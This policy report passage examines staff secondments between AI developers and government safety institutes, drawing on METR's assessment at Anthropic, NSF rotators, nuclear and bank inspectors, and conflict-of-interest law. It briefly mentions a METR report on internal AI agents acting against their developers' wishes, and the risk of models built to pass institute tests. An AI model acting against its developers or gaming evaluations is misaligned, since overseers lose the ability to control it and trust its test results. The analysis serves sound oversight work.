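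This kind of joint testing conveys much more than an exchange of documents. The same technical staff talked to each other for months while working on the same system, much like the repeated visits and calls that worked for the laser builders. If people can pass on tacit knowledge through regular contact, these staff passed on some of it. AISI's testers must have learned a good deal about how OpenAI's safeguards are put together, and OpenAI's engineers must have learned how skilled attackers think.

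Joint testing is limited to the subjects chosen for it. OpenAI gave AISI access to the parts of its system that bore on biological misuse and product security, because it wanted help with them. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that AISI saw how the company trains its models or how it weighs a release date against an unfinished test. Collins's hosts answered the questions that visitors knew to ask, and a joint project works in a similar way, since both sides agree on the questions beforehand. A secondee who works in the same building every day can learn about problems that nobody thought to ask about.

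### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, has come closer than any government institute to placing people inside a developer. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study, holding about 15 interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Over eleven weeks, that is a little over half the work one evaluator would do in a 12-month secondment. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the study.

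On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and space in its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the purpose is to close the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. A secondment has the same purpose, but METR's staff keep their own employer and managers, and METR publishes its results.

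METR learned things that outsiders could not have worked out from public information. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but disagreed with the company on a point of safety policy: METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

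The public saw little of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing parts included estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of what might slow the research down. Mowshowitz regretted the absence of that analysis in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

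Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is at least partly reasonable, because a description of how one company speeds up its research could be dangerous in the hands of the others. But Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. They leave the public relying on METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal.

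The subject seems to have made the difference, since companies apparently find it easier to let an outsider describe how their models misbehave than how they make them better. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and, apart from exceptions noted in the report, removed nothing important to its conclusions.

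METR's access also depended on Anthropic's continued consent. Partway through the assessment, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access. Before the results appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and too many social ties to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The published disagreement about the warning threshold is evidence that METR would not simply repeat the company's view, but it does not weaken the point about authority.

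A government secondee would be less able than METR to check a developer's claims. The host directs a secondee's work, so she could not choose which records to examine, and she could publish her findings only if her agreement allowed it. But a secondment is better for learning how to do the developer's work. Brinsa writes that METR worked from records and interviews for this assessment and did not ask to try the unreleased models. A secondee on a safety team would spend most of her time using such models.

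What METR learns can also reach governments indirectly, because METR is a partner of AISI and gives technical help to the European Commission's AI Office. METR's staff are practised evaluators, so they can teach evaluation. But they have only watched Anthropic train models. The laser study suggests that they would have trouble teaching others to do it, like Collins's unsuccessful middlemen.

### Hiring people for good

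A government institute can also acquire developers' knowledge by hiring their staff, as AISI did when it recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI. The joint tests of 2025 depended on earlier hiring of this kind. OpenAI gave AISI unusual access, but AISI could use it only because it already employed specialists in attacking AI systems and in biosecurity.

Permanent staff have time to pass on what they know. Singh and Agrawal found that a recruit's own use of her earlier ideas remained important for years, and the émigré chemists had their effect by bringing new people into their fields. A secondee who leaves after 12 months may go just as her colleagues are starting to work without her help. If an institute can persuade someone to leave a developer and join it permanently, it should normally prefer that to a secondment.

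Because of the pay gap, an institute will persuade only some of the people it wants. Those who come may care more about safety than those who refuse, or may have already earned enough money. They may also be less attached to training models, which is the work the institute knows least about. Leung had led a governance team, so she presumably arrived knowing more about how OpenAI makes decisions than about how it trains a model. A secondment could attract an engineer who likes her job and doesn't intend to leave it.

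Recruitment also moves knowledge in only one direction. When a developer hires a government weapons expert, the government loses that expert. One member of the METR team that carried out an assessment at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Any evaluator who does well inside a developer may get a similar offer, so an institute that lends its best people should expect to lose some of them.

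### What a returning secondee can use

The case for secondments could fail even if an evaluator learns a great deal at the developer. She may not be allowed to use what she learned, or it may be out of date by the time she can.

Anthropic's redactions give a good idea of what a developer would forbid a returning evaluator to repeat. They covered details of research progress and bottlenecks, which are among the things an institute would most like to know. METR could at least publish its conclusions, but a secondee would normally need the company's agreement to share even those with her colleagues.

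She would still be a better evaluator. Suppose during her year at the developer she had watched a model fail a test of programming skill a dozen times, and learned to spot when the fault lay in the test. Back at AISI, she could correct the same fault in AISI's own tests without revealing anything about the company. Collins argued that a scientist's skill cannot be separated from the scientist, which makes it hard for a confidentiality clause to take it away.

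Other cases are less clear. Suppose she knows from the developer's confidential results that one of its models is much better at a task than it appeared in AISI's test. If she asks her colleagues to rerun the test with better tools, she hasn't disclosed the result, but she has used it to decide what to do. She couldn't easily forget it, and anyone who suspected her of acting on it would struggle to prove it. A cautious evaluator might keep quiet, and AISI would then have gained less from her year away than if she had spent it testing the model from outside.

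A secondee's knowledge may also go out of date faster as AI progress speeds up. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's composite index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If knowledge of a developer's methods ages faster by the same factor, an evaluator who returned from a secondment a year ago is now as far behind as one who had been back for nearly two years at the old pace. The comparison is rough, because benchmark scores can rise without any change in how people work. METR also found a smaller acceleration, of about 1.4 times, when it included other developers' models.

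The details of a training method may be obsolete within months, but the habit of distrusting a low score should remain useful for as long as people test models. Knowledge of who makes decisions at a company, and which arguments they listen to, should stay useful until the company reorganises. A series of short secondments would help keep the short-lived knowledge current, though each new secondee would spend the first weeks learning how the host organisation works.

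The second objection applies less to government expertise in weapons, because the chemistry of nerve agents does not change every few months and a developer's need for someone who understands it grows as models improve. Secrecy is the greater difficulty. A government chemist at a developer could mark a model's answers as harmless or dangerous without explaining why, but enough of her marks would begin to reveal her reasons.

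## How have staff exchanges worked in other technical fields?

Known secondments between AI institutes and developers are too few to judge whether they work, but other technical fields have exchanged staff for decades. The best-documented scheme, at an American agency that funds science, has borrowed hundreds of academics. Official reviews did not establish whether these academics improved the agency's decisions, and the clearest measured benefit went to the universities that lent them. Nuclear and bank regulators instead station their own employees inside companies and move them on after some years.

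### Rotating scientists at the National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for about a quarter of the federally supported basic research at American colleges and universities. Since 1970 it has borrowed academics, known as rotators, who find outside experts to review research proposals, then weigh the reviews and recommend which proposals to fund. Most rotators come under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, stay for a year or two and remain employees of their universities.

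NSF had between 162 and 190 rotators under the act at the end of each fiscal year from 2008 to 2017, according to *National Science Foundation* (2018), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They made up about 12 per cent of NSF's workforce. A smaller group came as temporary federal employees.

NSF values rotators for their fresh knowledge of research and their ties to other scientists. It often pairs a rotator in a senior post with a permanent deputy who knows how the agency works. One permanent employee told GAO that a senior rotator's inexperience, without such a deputy, caused inefficiencies throughout the first year.

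The US National Science Foundation (NSF) matches what its rotators, who are researchers on temporary assignment, earn at their home institutions, even when this exceeds the federal pay limit. In the 2017 fiscal year, 63 of the 162 rotators earned more than $187,000, the top of the senior executive scale. Those 63 earned about $224,000 on average, and the highest salary was about $311,000. More than half of them worked in the computing and engineering directorates. NSF considered capping rotators' pay but decided against it because a cap would have made recruitment harder, especially in those two fields.

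Borrowing staff cost the US National Science Foundation (NSF) more than hiring them. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cost Associated with NSF's Use of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignees* (2013) compared 184 full-time rotators, who were on temporary assignment from other institutions, with permanent staff in similar posts. The rotators cost an extra $6.7 million a year, or about $36,000 each, and salaries accounted for less than half of the difference.

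| Expense | Average extra cost per rotator, 2012 | Included in NSF's 2022 comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $16,420 | Yes |
| Benefits such as pensions and health insurance | $4,278 | Yes |
| Relocation or temporary living costs | $7,819 | No |
| Trips to continue their own research | $5,856 | No |
| Lost consulting income | $1,836 | No, NSF had stopped paying it |
| State tax | $239 | No |
| Total | $36,448 | |

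From 2017, NSF stopped replacing rotators' lost consulting income, limited their paid trips home to 12 a year and required universities to cover at least 10 per cent of salary and benefits. *Rotator Study* (Freyman, 2022), an evaluation for NSF, found that rotators had cost less than comparable permanent staff since the 2019 fiscal year, but it compared only salary and benefits. Living costs, trips and tax payments made up almost two-fifths of the extra cost of rotators in 2012, so NSF may still have been paying more for a rotator overall.

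It is even less clear whether rotators made NSF better at choosing research. In 2001, GAO's *National Science Foundation* reviewed 45 loans of NSF's own staff to other organisations and told the agency to document what each loan had achieved. In 2013 the inspector general found that nobody at NSF was responsible for measuring the effect of rotating staff. In 2018 NSF still had not fully evaluated its rotators, partly because they blend into the permanent workforce and their contribution is hard to separate.

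Freyman wrote her study in response to GAO's criticism. She found that rotators were coming from more states and a wider range of institutions, but these figures don't measure what the rotators achieved.

### What rotators took home

The evidence about the universities is better. *Learning by Seconding*, by Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein, compared changes in NSF funding for academics whose colleague had returned from a rotation at NSF with changes for similar academics in departments without a returning rotator. The rotators' colleagues raised considerably more money.

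Interviews and further tests suggested that rotators directed colleagues towards topics with good funding opportunities, showed them how to make proposals appeal to reviewers, and explained the application process. Kolympiris and colleagues concluded that the extra money came from rotators sharing this knowledge rather than exploiting their position.

This is the most direct evidence that secondees bring useful knowledge home and pass it on. It also suggests that a host should consider what it is teaching them. Academics who learn what reviewers like may do better research or just write better applications, and we can't tell which from the amount of money they raise. Similarly, an engineer who returned to a developer from AISI could help her colleagues build safer models, or build models that do well on AISI's tests.

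### How NSF handled conflicts of interest

Rotators at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) judge proposals from the research community they will return to. They are not allowed to handle proposals in which they or their university have a financial interest. However, *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (NSF Office of Inspector General, 2015) describes a case in which the safeguards failed at almost every stage.

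The rotator arrived at NSF in March 2012. She had often signed letters supporting other people's proposals at her university, but nobody at NSF drew up a plan for handling those proposals. An official asked her for a list of them and never received it. She put off a required ethics course for nine months, then took a less detailed online version on the last permitted day. Her financial disclosure form was almost a year late, and the first version she submitted was blank.

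She recommended funding a project even though two of its three reviews were negative. She had written a letter supporting the project and had recently worked with its leaders. NSF's ethics official recommended ending her assignment and asking another division to re-examine the awards. NSF did not renew the assignment, but it let her supervisor, who had openly defended her, arrange the re-examination.

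The supervisor told his managers that an independent reviewer had found no bias, although the reviewer had not yet reported. The reviewer saw little justification for the award and worried about favouritism. NSF later proposed to dismiss the supervisor, and he retired. The managers who arranged a second review did not tell the new reviewer about the rotator's conflicts of interest either, to avoid influencing her.

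This case involved one rotator in one division, and the inspector general did not know how common such problems were. The permanent staff were as much to blame as the rotator. They let her make funding recommendations before she had completed her training, and one of them misled his managers about the check. Managers at an AI institute that borrows a skilled engineer will also depend on the engineer's work and may be reluctant to restrict it.

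Two years later, NSF's inspector general tested the safeguards across the agency and reported the results in *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017). NSF's computer system displayed a warning when rotators opened a proposal with which they had a recorded connection, and only one current rotator lacked such a warning. But users could click past it. Three rotators did so at the auditors' request, though they were uncomfortable doing it, and one, a division head, could open the confidential reviews of her own proposal. NSF considered the risk too low to justify changing the system.

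The auditors also found that in 2014 three rotators submitted proposals for their own research while working at NSF. The agency funded two of the proposals, awarding $783,506 for one on the day the rotator left. NSF's rules allow rotators to seek money to continue earlier work but not to start new work, and its lawyers thought that two of the three proposals were continuations. The auditors found no reference to earlier work in any of the three.

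Former rotators may lead an NSF project as soon as they leave, but for a year a substitute must deal with NSF on their behalf. NSF did not always make sure they had one.

Rotators' authority over permanent staff was a separate problem. In July 2022 OPM told agencies that borrowed staff could lead projects but could not rate, reward or discipline federal employees. At NSF, 27 of the 279 supervisors were still rotators in October 2024, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025). These 27 included half of the division directors. They supervised 197 people directly and another 827 further down their chains of command.

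NSF has since removed rotators from these posts. Zhang (2026) reported in *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* that permanent staff now headed seven of the eight directorates, the eighth post was vacant, and rotators no longer supervised federal employees.

The scheme is also shrinking. The National Science Foundation's memo *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (May 2025) set out a plan to cut temporary staff, including rotators, from 368 to 70, mostly by not renewing their appointments. NSF planned to keep some of them in AI and other fields. An agency that relies on borrowed experts can therefore lose most of them within a few years by letting their appointments expire.

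### The same act in other agencies

NSF relied on the act far more than any other science agency that the inspector general examined in 2012. Rotators made up less than 1 per cent of the workforce at each of five others, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the 2015 fiscal year, NSF had 176 people under the act, NIH 78 and NASA 55, according to the science policy news service FYI.

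Congress meant the Intergovernmental Personnel Act mainly to strengthen state and local governments. Federal agencies at first used it to send staff to those governments, but since 1975 they have mostly used it to bring in people from universities, according to GAO's *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program*. GAO's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970* (1989) reports that 36 agencies made 3,996 agreements in the five fiscal years to 1988, or about 800 a year. GAO found in 2022 that OPM did not have complete data, so it is hard to say whether agencies use the act more or less today.

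That review looked at the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA and the agency that manages federal property. Officials there said the act helped them fill highly technical gaps with little paperwork, according to Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022). The newsletter FEDweek reported that such loans cost less than "other means of gaining skills or expertise". This does not necessarily contradict the NSF audit, which compared rotators only with permanent employees and covered an agency that was unusually generous with pay and expenses.

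Agencies can also agree to poor terms for staff exchanges. GAO's *Review of Selected Agencies' Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignments* (1983) examined 436 loans at four agencies, including the Department of Commerce, which now houses CAISI. The auditors thought that 66 of the loans divided the costs inappropriately. In 20 of these, the agency had paid a larger share than its benefit from the loan justified.

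In 2022 Congress set up a programme that let federal cybersecurity staff spend six to 12 months at another agency, but agencies barely used it. By 2026, according to GAO, it had "effectively been halted" because of a lack of resources and changed priorities. The programme moved staff only within one government, so company shares and foreign laws did not complicate it.

### Company staff at the National Cyber Security Centre

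Britain's Industry 100 scheme more closely resembles an exchange with AI developers, because it brings company employees into a security agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. When the centre officially opened in 2017, Philip Hammond, then chancellor, said it would invite businesses to lend it up to 100 people. According to Silicon UK's *NCSC To Train Private-Sector Security Staff*, they would "test and challenge the government's thinking", then use what they had learned to improve security in industry.

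The secondees work part-time, from one day a week to one day a month, and their companies keep paying them. The NCSC says this arrangement is meant "to maintain independence", while the American ban on outside pay is based on the assumption that such pay threatens independence. The NCSC's view makes more sense for someone who spends a day a week there than for someone who works only for the government and makes its decisions.

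Part-time work makes the scheme smaller than its name suggests. A hundred people each working one day a week would do the work of 20 full-time staff. At one day a month, they would do the work of about five.

The centre planned to have 100 secondees by the end of the 2017/18 financial year, as VOA reported at the launch. It had to advertise again for specialists in areas such as web security and connected devices, according to UKAuthority's *National Cyber Security Centre says it still has roles to fill*. Neither report shows whether it met its target.

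Staff from competing companies work side by side at the centre. A witness told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the scheme was "neutral territory" and a way to relieve short-term shortages of specialists. If rival AI developers each lent someone to AISI for a day a week, those people could work together on shared problems, such as preventing the theft of their companies' models.

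But the main accounts of Industry 100 come from the NCSC, ministers and supporters in industry, who explain the scheme's purpose but don't measure its results. The scheme also doesn't face the hardest problem in AI evaluation, because a bank and the NCSC both want to keep hackers out of the bank. AISI and a developer both want safe models, but AISI's findings could embarrass the developer or delay a product.

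AISI's parent ministry has used a similar design. According to techUK's *DSIT opportunities*, it offered technology specialists from industry 25 part-time places, each lasting 12 months. The aim was to modernise public services and speed up growth through AI. The scheme therefore shows that the ministry can borrow company staff for AI work, but not that it has borrowed any to test models.

### Accountants in the Treasury and the tax authority

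In Britain, the Treasury and the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), borrowed specialists from the four largest accountancy firms to advise them on tax law. The firms also profited from weaknesses in the tax rules by advising companies and wealthy people on how to pay less tax. They earned £2 billion a year from tax work and had nearly 9,000 people giving tax advice, according to UK Parliament's *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance* (2013).

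In April 2013, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee attacked the secondment of Big Four tax staff to government. Its chair, Margaret Hodge, argued that secondees went back to their firms knowing the loopholes in new laws and could show clients how to use them. "The poacher, turned gamekeeper for a time, returns to poaching," she said, as quoted in Public Finance's *PAC slams 'conflict of interest' of Big Four tax staff in Whitehall*. The committee wanted a code of conduct for tax advisers that would ban the practice.

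The firms and the government rejected the charge. Jane McCormick, KPMG's head of tax in Britain, said its secondees gave technical and commercial advice but neither drafted laws nor decided policy (*PAC's analysis 'bears almost no resemblance to reality'*, Tax Journal). David Gauke, the responsible Treasury minister, called the committee's warning "absurd" (*Tax avoidance*, The Independent). *The Public Accounts Committee is wrong about the loaning of tax advisers* (2013), in the trade magazine Taxation, argued that both sides benefited and that HMRC needed broad commercial knowledge.

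McCormick's reply does not fully answer Hodge, who was mainly worried about what secondees learn. A secondee who never writes legislation can still discover which loopholes officials have missed. The NSF study makes Hodge's concern more plausible, since it found that people who return from a public body teach their colleagues how to succeed with it, but it does not show that the accountants did the same. That would require tracing particular avoidance schemes to what particular secondees had learned.

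The government also needed to understand how companies arrange their affairs to write good tax law, and few people know this better than the companies' advisers. Two years later, the committee still did not have the code of conduct it wanted, and a follow-up inquiry again called for one, according to UK Parliament.

This case is uncomfortably similar to the situation in AI. In both, a few large firms employ much of the expertise, the public body has far less money, and knowing what it misses is commercially valuable. A developer's engineer who helped AISI design a test would learn what the test missed. McCormick's defence would be weaker for her than for the accountants, because designing the test is the work AISI would want her to do.

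### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Regulators can learn how a company works without borrowing its staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. These resident inspectors usually live near the plant, but only the government employs them. Unlike secondees, they take no orders from the company and have no job there to return to.

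The predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a trial of resident inspectors in 1974, and the NRC adopted the idea in 1977. It had 20 resident inspectors in 1978. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

Daily contact with plant staff raised early fears that inspectors would become less objective. NRC (1999) lists the precautions that followed, including a stronger code of conduct, frequent contact with regional supervisors, a limit on the time spent at one plant and a second inspector at every site. The NRC also requires inspectors to disclose any earlier relationships with people at the plant and discourages them from attending social events with plant employees, according to NRC (2022). The current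 manual, NRC (2026), requires them to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site.

The NRC's time limit on inspectors' postings was five years until the late 1990s, and then seven. The commission raised it to ten in September 2025, and *Staff Requirements* (NRC, 2025) gives continued difficulty in filling the posts as the reason. Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who called the inspectors the agency's "eyes and ears", voted for the change (*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, 2025).

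Forced moves are hard on inspectors and their families. The NRC once estimated that an inspector who had to relocate would lose about $57,700 on average. It also recognized that moving an inspector could help or harm safety, because a plant with problems might need a fresh look or someone who knew it well.

The evidence that rotation keeps inspectors objective is weak. In NRC (1997), the agency's staff wrote that the five-year limit "appears to have contributed" to objectivity, which is an impression rather than a measurement. The commission has told its staff to assess the ten-year limit after a suitable time, but the reason for the change would require them to assess only its effects on recruitment and related matters. Comparing what inspectors find in their second and ninth years at a plant would be more useful for judging objectivity.

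### Examiners inside large banks

American bank regulators also station staff in the companies they supervise. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, says that every large bank has resident examiners and that the very largest have hundreds. It has an interest in making supervision sound burdensome, and calls some of its evidence anecdotal. But the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three main federal regulators, reports more than 3,000 examiners, and the Federal Reserve has over 2,300.

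The main fear is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. In 2019, when the US Government Accountability Office examined the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, it noted that some analyses name capture as one possible cause of the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Examiners who spend years in the same bank may come to see its problems as its managers do, even if nobody offers them money or a job.

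The OCC and the Federal Reserve rotate the people in charge of supervising large banks every five years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rotated some of its examiners but let case managers for large banks stay with the same bank indefinitely, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. GAO argued that rotation "could limit close relationships" between case managers and banks. Rotation is a sensible precaution, but GAO's argument is not evidence that it makes examiners tougher.

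GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* found that missing data and a lack of evaluations hampered the Federal Reserve's policies on conflicts of interest.

The OCC also planned to move its examiners out of large banks' offices, presumably to distance them from the banks, but the head of the agency cancelled the plan. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*, which reported this, also recalled a former Goldman Sachs employee who admitted to illegally obtaining confidential documents from a friend at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Rotation or a separate office would not necessarily have prevented that, because the friendship did not depend on where the examiner sat.

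### What carries over to AI

An AI institute could adopt several of these practices with few resources. It could agree a written plan for managing a secondee's conflicts of interest before her first day, and withhold access to her employer's files until she completes her training. Its computers should block those files rather than display a warning. She could work alongside a permanent colleague and have no say over anyone's pay or promotion. The institute should also decide at the start what it hopes to gain, such as finding faults that its tests would otherwise miss, because NSF found it hard to separate rotators' contributions afterwards.

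Other practices depend on having many organisations to work with. NSF received 48,100 proposals in the 2014 fiscal year, so a rotator who avoided those from her own university still had plenty of others to handle. AI has only a handful of leading developers. If an institute stationed evaluators at developers and rotated them as the NRC does, each would move from one company to a direct rival, carrying knowledge that the first company would want to protect. Time back at the institute between postings would help, but would leave fewer evaluators at developers.

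AI also changes too quickly for the regulators' time limits to be a good guide. Nuclear reactors run for decades, so an inspector's knowledge of a plant stays useful. AISI and CAISI are three years old, so a five-year limit would not yet have required anyone to move. AI evaluators would probably need to rotate much sooner, and handovers would then take up more of each posting. The NRC normally allows about three months for a new inspector to overlap with the old one, which would be a quarter of a 12-month posting.

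Resident inspectors and bank examiners also have a legal right of access, so a nuclear plant or bank cannot send them away because it dislikes their findings. Most governments have no comparable right to inspect an AI developer's work on site, although the EU has binding rules for general-purpose models. METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices only because the company agreed to it. An institute could adopt the NRC's rules on objectivity without a new law, but it could not guarantee its staff the same access.

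Pay may be the greatest difference. NSF could afford to match university salaries because they were only modestly higher than federal pay. Even the 63 rotators who earned more than the federal limit exceeded it by only about a fifth on average. An institute that borrowed a sought-after AI researcher with a $2 million package on NSF's terms, with the home employer covering 10 per cent, would pay $1.8 million a year, almost a fifth of CAISI's annual allocation.

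Industry 100 avoids this cost by having the company pay the whole salary. For one day a week of the same researcher's time, the developer would pay $400,000 a year and lose the work she would otherwise have done. A developer might well accept that to defend itself against hackers, but it would have less reason to accept it for tests that could delay its next model.

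## What conflicts of interest arise, and how well do recusal and waiting periods handle them?

Exchanging researchers between a developer and a government institute can create four conflicts of interest. The researcher may have a financial stake in the home employer, feel loyal to it, hope for a later job with the host, or see information that would give one company an advantage over its competitors. The usual remedies are recusal, which means stepping aside from an official matter in which one has an interest, and waiting periods, which bar certain jobs or contacts for a time after someone leaves a public post. Recusal can deal with the financial stake, though it may exclude a secondee from much of the work. Waiting periods hardly help with a secondee from a developer, because she goes straight back to her company.

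### Which conflicts arise in each direction

An engineer seconded from a developer to a government institute may keep a financial stake in the company. If her shares are still vesting, a bad test result for the company could cost her money. A government evaluator seconded to a developer normally has no such stake, since her salary and pension don't depend on the company's success.

Loyalty is harder to remove than a financial stake. An engineer who has sold all her shares still has friends at the company and a manager there who will decide on her next promotion. She may also sincerely believe that the company builds models the right way, since she helped develop its methods. A government evaluator seconded to a developer is also loyal to her institute, and the public mostly wants that. The developer has more reason to worry, and its staff may speak less freely in front of someone who will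 test their models next year.

The hope of a later job with the host mainly affects government evaluators on loan to a developer, which could pay them several times their current salary. An engineer on loan to an institute is unlikely to want a civil service post, but she may be testing the models of several other companies that could hire her, so she faces much the same temptation.

A developer's engineer who tests a rival's unreleased model while on secondment learns what it can do and perhaps when the rival plans to release it. A government evaluator seconded to a developer does not compete with other developers, but her host can watch how a government tester works, an opportunity its competitors don't have.

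| Conflict | Developer's engineer in a government institute | Government evaluator at a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake in the home employer | Strong if she keeps shares | Normally none |
| Loyalty to the home employer | Strong | Present, but mostly in the public interest |
| Hope of a later job with the host | Weak, though a rival whose models she tests might hire her | Strong |
| Advantage over competitors | Strong, through rivals' unreleased models | Indirect, because the host learns how the institute tests |

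### Section 208 and recusal

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in official matters in which they have a financial interest. An official breaks this law only if she takes part personally and substantially, for example by running a test or recommending a decision. The matter must also be a "particular matter", such as a contract, an evaluation of one model, or a standard aimed at a small and identifiable group of companies, and it must have a direct and predictable effect on her financial interests.

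The law treats some other parties' interests as the official's own, including those of her spouse, any organisation that employs her, and anyone with whom she is negotiating for a job or has an arrangement about one. According to the Office of Government Ethics, an employer's interests count whether it is a business or a non-profit, and whether or not it pays her.

An engineer on leave from OpenAI is still its employee and has an arrangement to return, so section 208 would bar her from testing OpenAI's models even if she sold all her shares. Owning shares adds to the temptation to favor the company, but the argument over whether such engineers may keep them makes less difference to their work than one might expect.

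For a government evaluator at a developer, the part of Section 208 about job negotiations matters most. It applies once she starts negotiating with the company, and a related regulation requires her to step aside earlier, once she has sent in a CV or given a recruiter any answer but a refusal. Neither rule covers hoping for a job, so an evaluator who tries to please the company and applies only after finishing her last report on it hasn't broken either.

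The law has some exceptions. An official may work on a matter involving a listed company if she owns no more than $15,000 of its shares, and an agency can waive the ban if it decides her interest is too small to affect her integrity. A professor on leave from a university may work on general matters that affect the university along with others like it, but the regulations have no such exception for an engineer on leave from a company.

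A separate federal rule on impartiality covers relationships as well as money. An official should not normally work on a matter involving a company that employed her within the past year if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. The agency can still let her take part if its need for her outweighs that concern.

Britain relies on the Civil Service Code and on contracts rather than a criminal law like section 208, and the ministry decides which matters a secondee must avoid. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published its own conflict-of-interest rules for staff who come from developers, so outsiders can't tell which tests either institute would let them work on.

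### The dispute over the Tech Force

The Justice Department advised that US Tech Force managers on leave from companies could generally keep their unvested shares, but it assumed that they would stay out of matters affecting those companies. In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, Richard Painter, a former ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said the greater risk lies in section 208, which the opinion only touched on. He said that advising the government on AI while owning AI shares "would have been a no-go" in his time, and that he would not have made an ethics lawyer "babysit" someone who did.

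Two other lawyers were more worried about loyalty. Michael Fallings, managing partner of a law firm, asked which employer such a person would be more loyal to, and expected ethical problems that nobody could foresee until people started work. Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked whether the managers would serve the public or steer decisions towards their companies, and thought they should leave their company jobs first. She also objected that the government was bringing in outsiders after pushing out thousands of its own technologists.

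OPM mainly defends the scheme as a way to recruit people. Kevin Hennecken, a senior adviser to its director, argued on the agency's blog that making people forfeit their deferred pay would be unworkable. The Justice Department's lawyers similarly warned against "wholly unnecessary obstacles to recruiting qualified people", as quoted by MeriTalk. On conflicts of interest, OPM says the managers will recuse themselves.

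OPM has a good case that few people would come if they had to give up several years' worth of shares, and Brown's remedy would keep most of them out. But this doesn't show that recusal will work once they arrive. Painter said it was hard to tell how easy recusal would be without knowing more about what the managers would do. Recusal is particularly hard at an institute that tests AI models, because nearly every matter there affects some developer.

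### An engineer from one of five developers

Suppose an institute tests the models of five developers, A to E, and an engineer on leave from A joins it for a year of 220 working days. The institute would like her to spend 20 days testing each developer's models (100 days in all), 40 days ranking all five developers, 30 days on thresholds (the test results at which it would call a model dangerous), and 50 days on general tools and research. A real institute would divide the time differently, but it would face the same problem.

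| Work she must avoid | Days lost | Days left | Share of the job left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 220 | 100% |
| Tests of A's models | 20 | 200 | 91% |
| Also comparisons that include A | 40 | 160 | 73% |
| Also thresholds that apply to A | 30 | 130 | 59% |
| Also tests of the other four developers' models | 80 | 50 | 23% |

If the secondee from A is recused only from A's models, the institute loses just 20 days of her work. She would spend 80 of her remaining 130 days testing her own company's competitors, and a ranking affects A even if she worked only on the scores of B and C. A threshold for all five developers also applies to A, and section 208 would probably cover it because five companies are a small and identifiable group.

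It is debatable whether she should do those tests. If she finds a serious fault in B's model, B may have to delay its release, and A may win some of its customers. Lawyers could disagree about whether that gain is direct and predictable enough for section 208 to apply. The gain would be negligible in an industry with hundreds of companies, but it might not be in one with only five. She would also learn about B's unreleased model, which A would like to understand. A cautious institute would keep her away from all the developers' models, leaving her only 50 days of the original work.

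The institute could have her spend the rest of her year on tools, but that creates a smaller conflict. Her tools will later test A's models, and she knows better than her colleagues how those models behave under test. She might unintentionally build a tool that makes them look better than they are. A colleague should check the tool by planting known faults in several developers' models and seeing whether it finds the faults in A's models as reliably as those in the others.

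Recusal also restricts only what she does, so if she sits beside the team that tests B's model, she can still learn the results. The institute would have to keep her out of that team's files and meetings too, which is difficult in an organisation with a few dozen staff.

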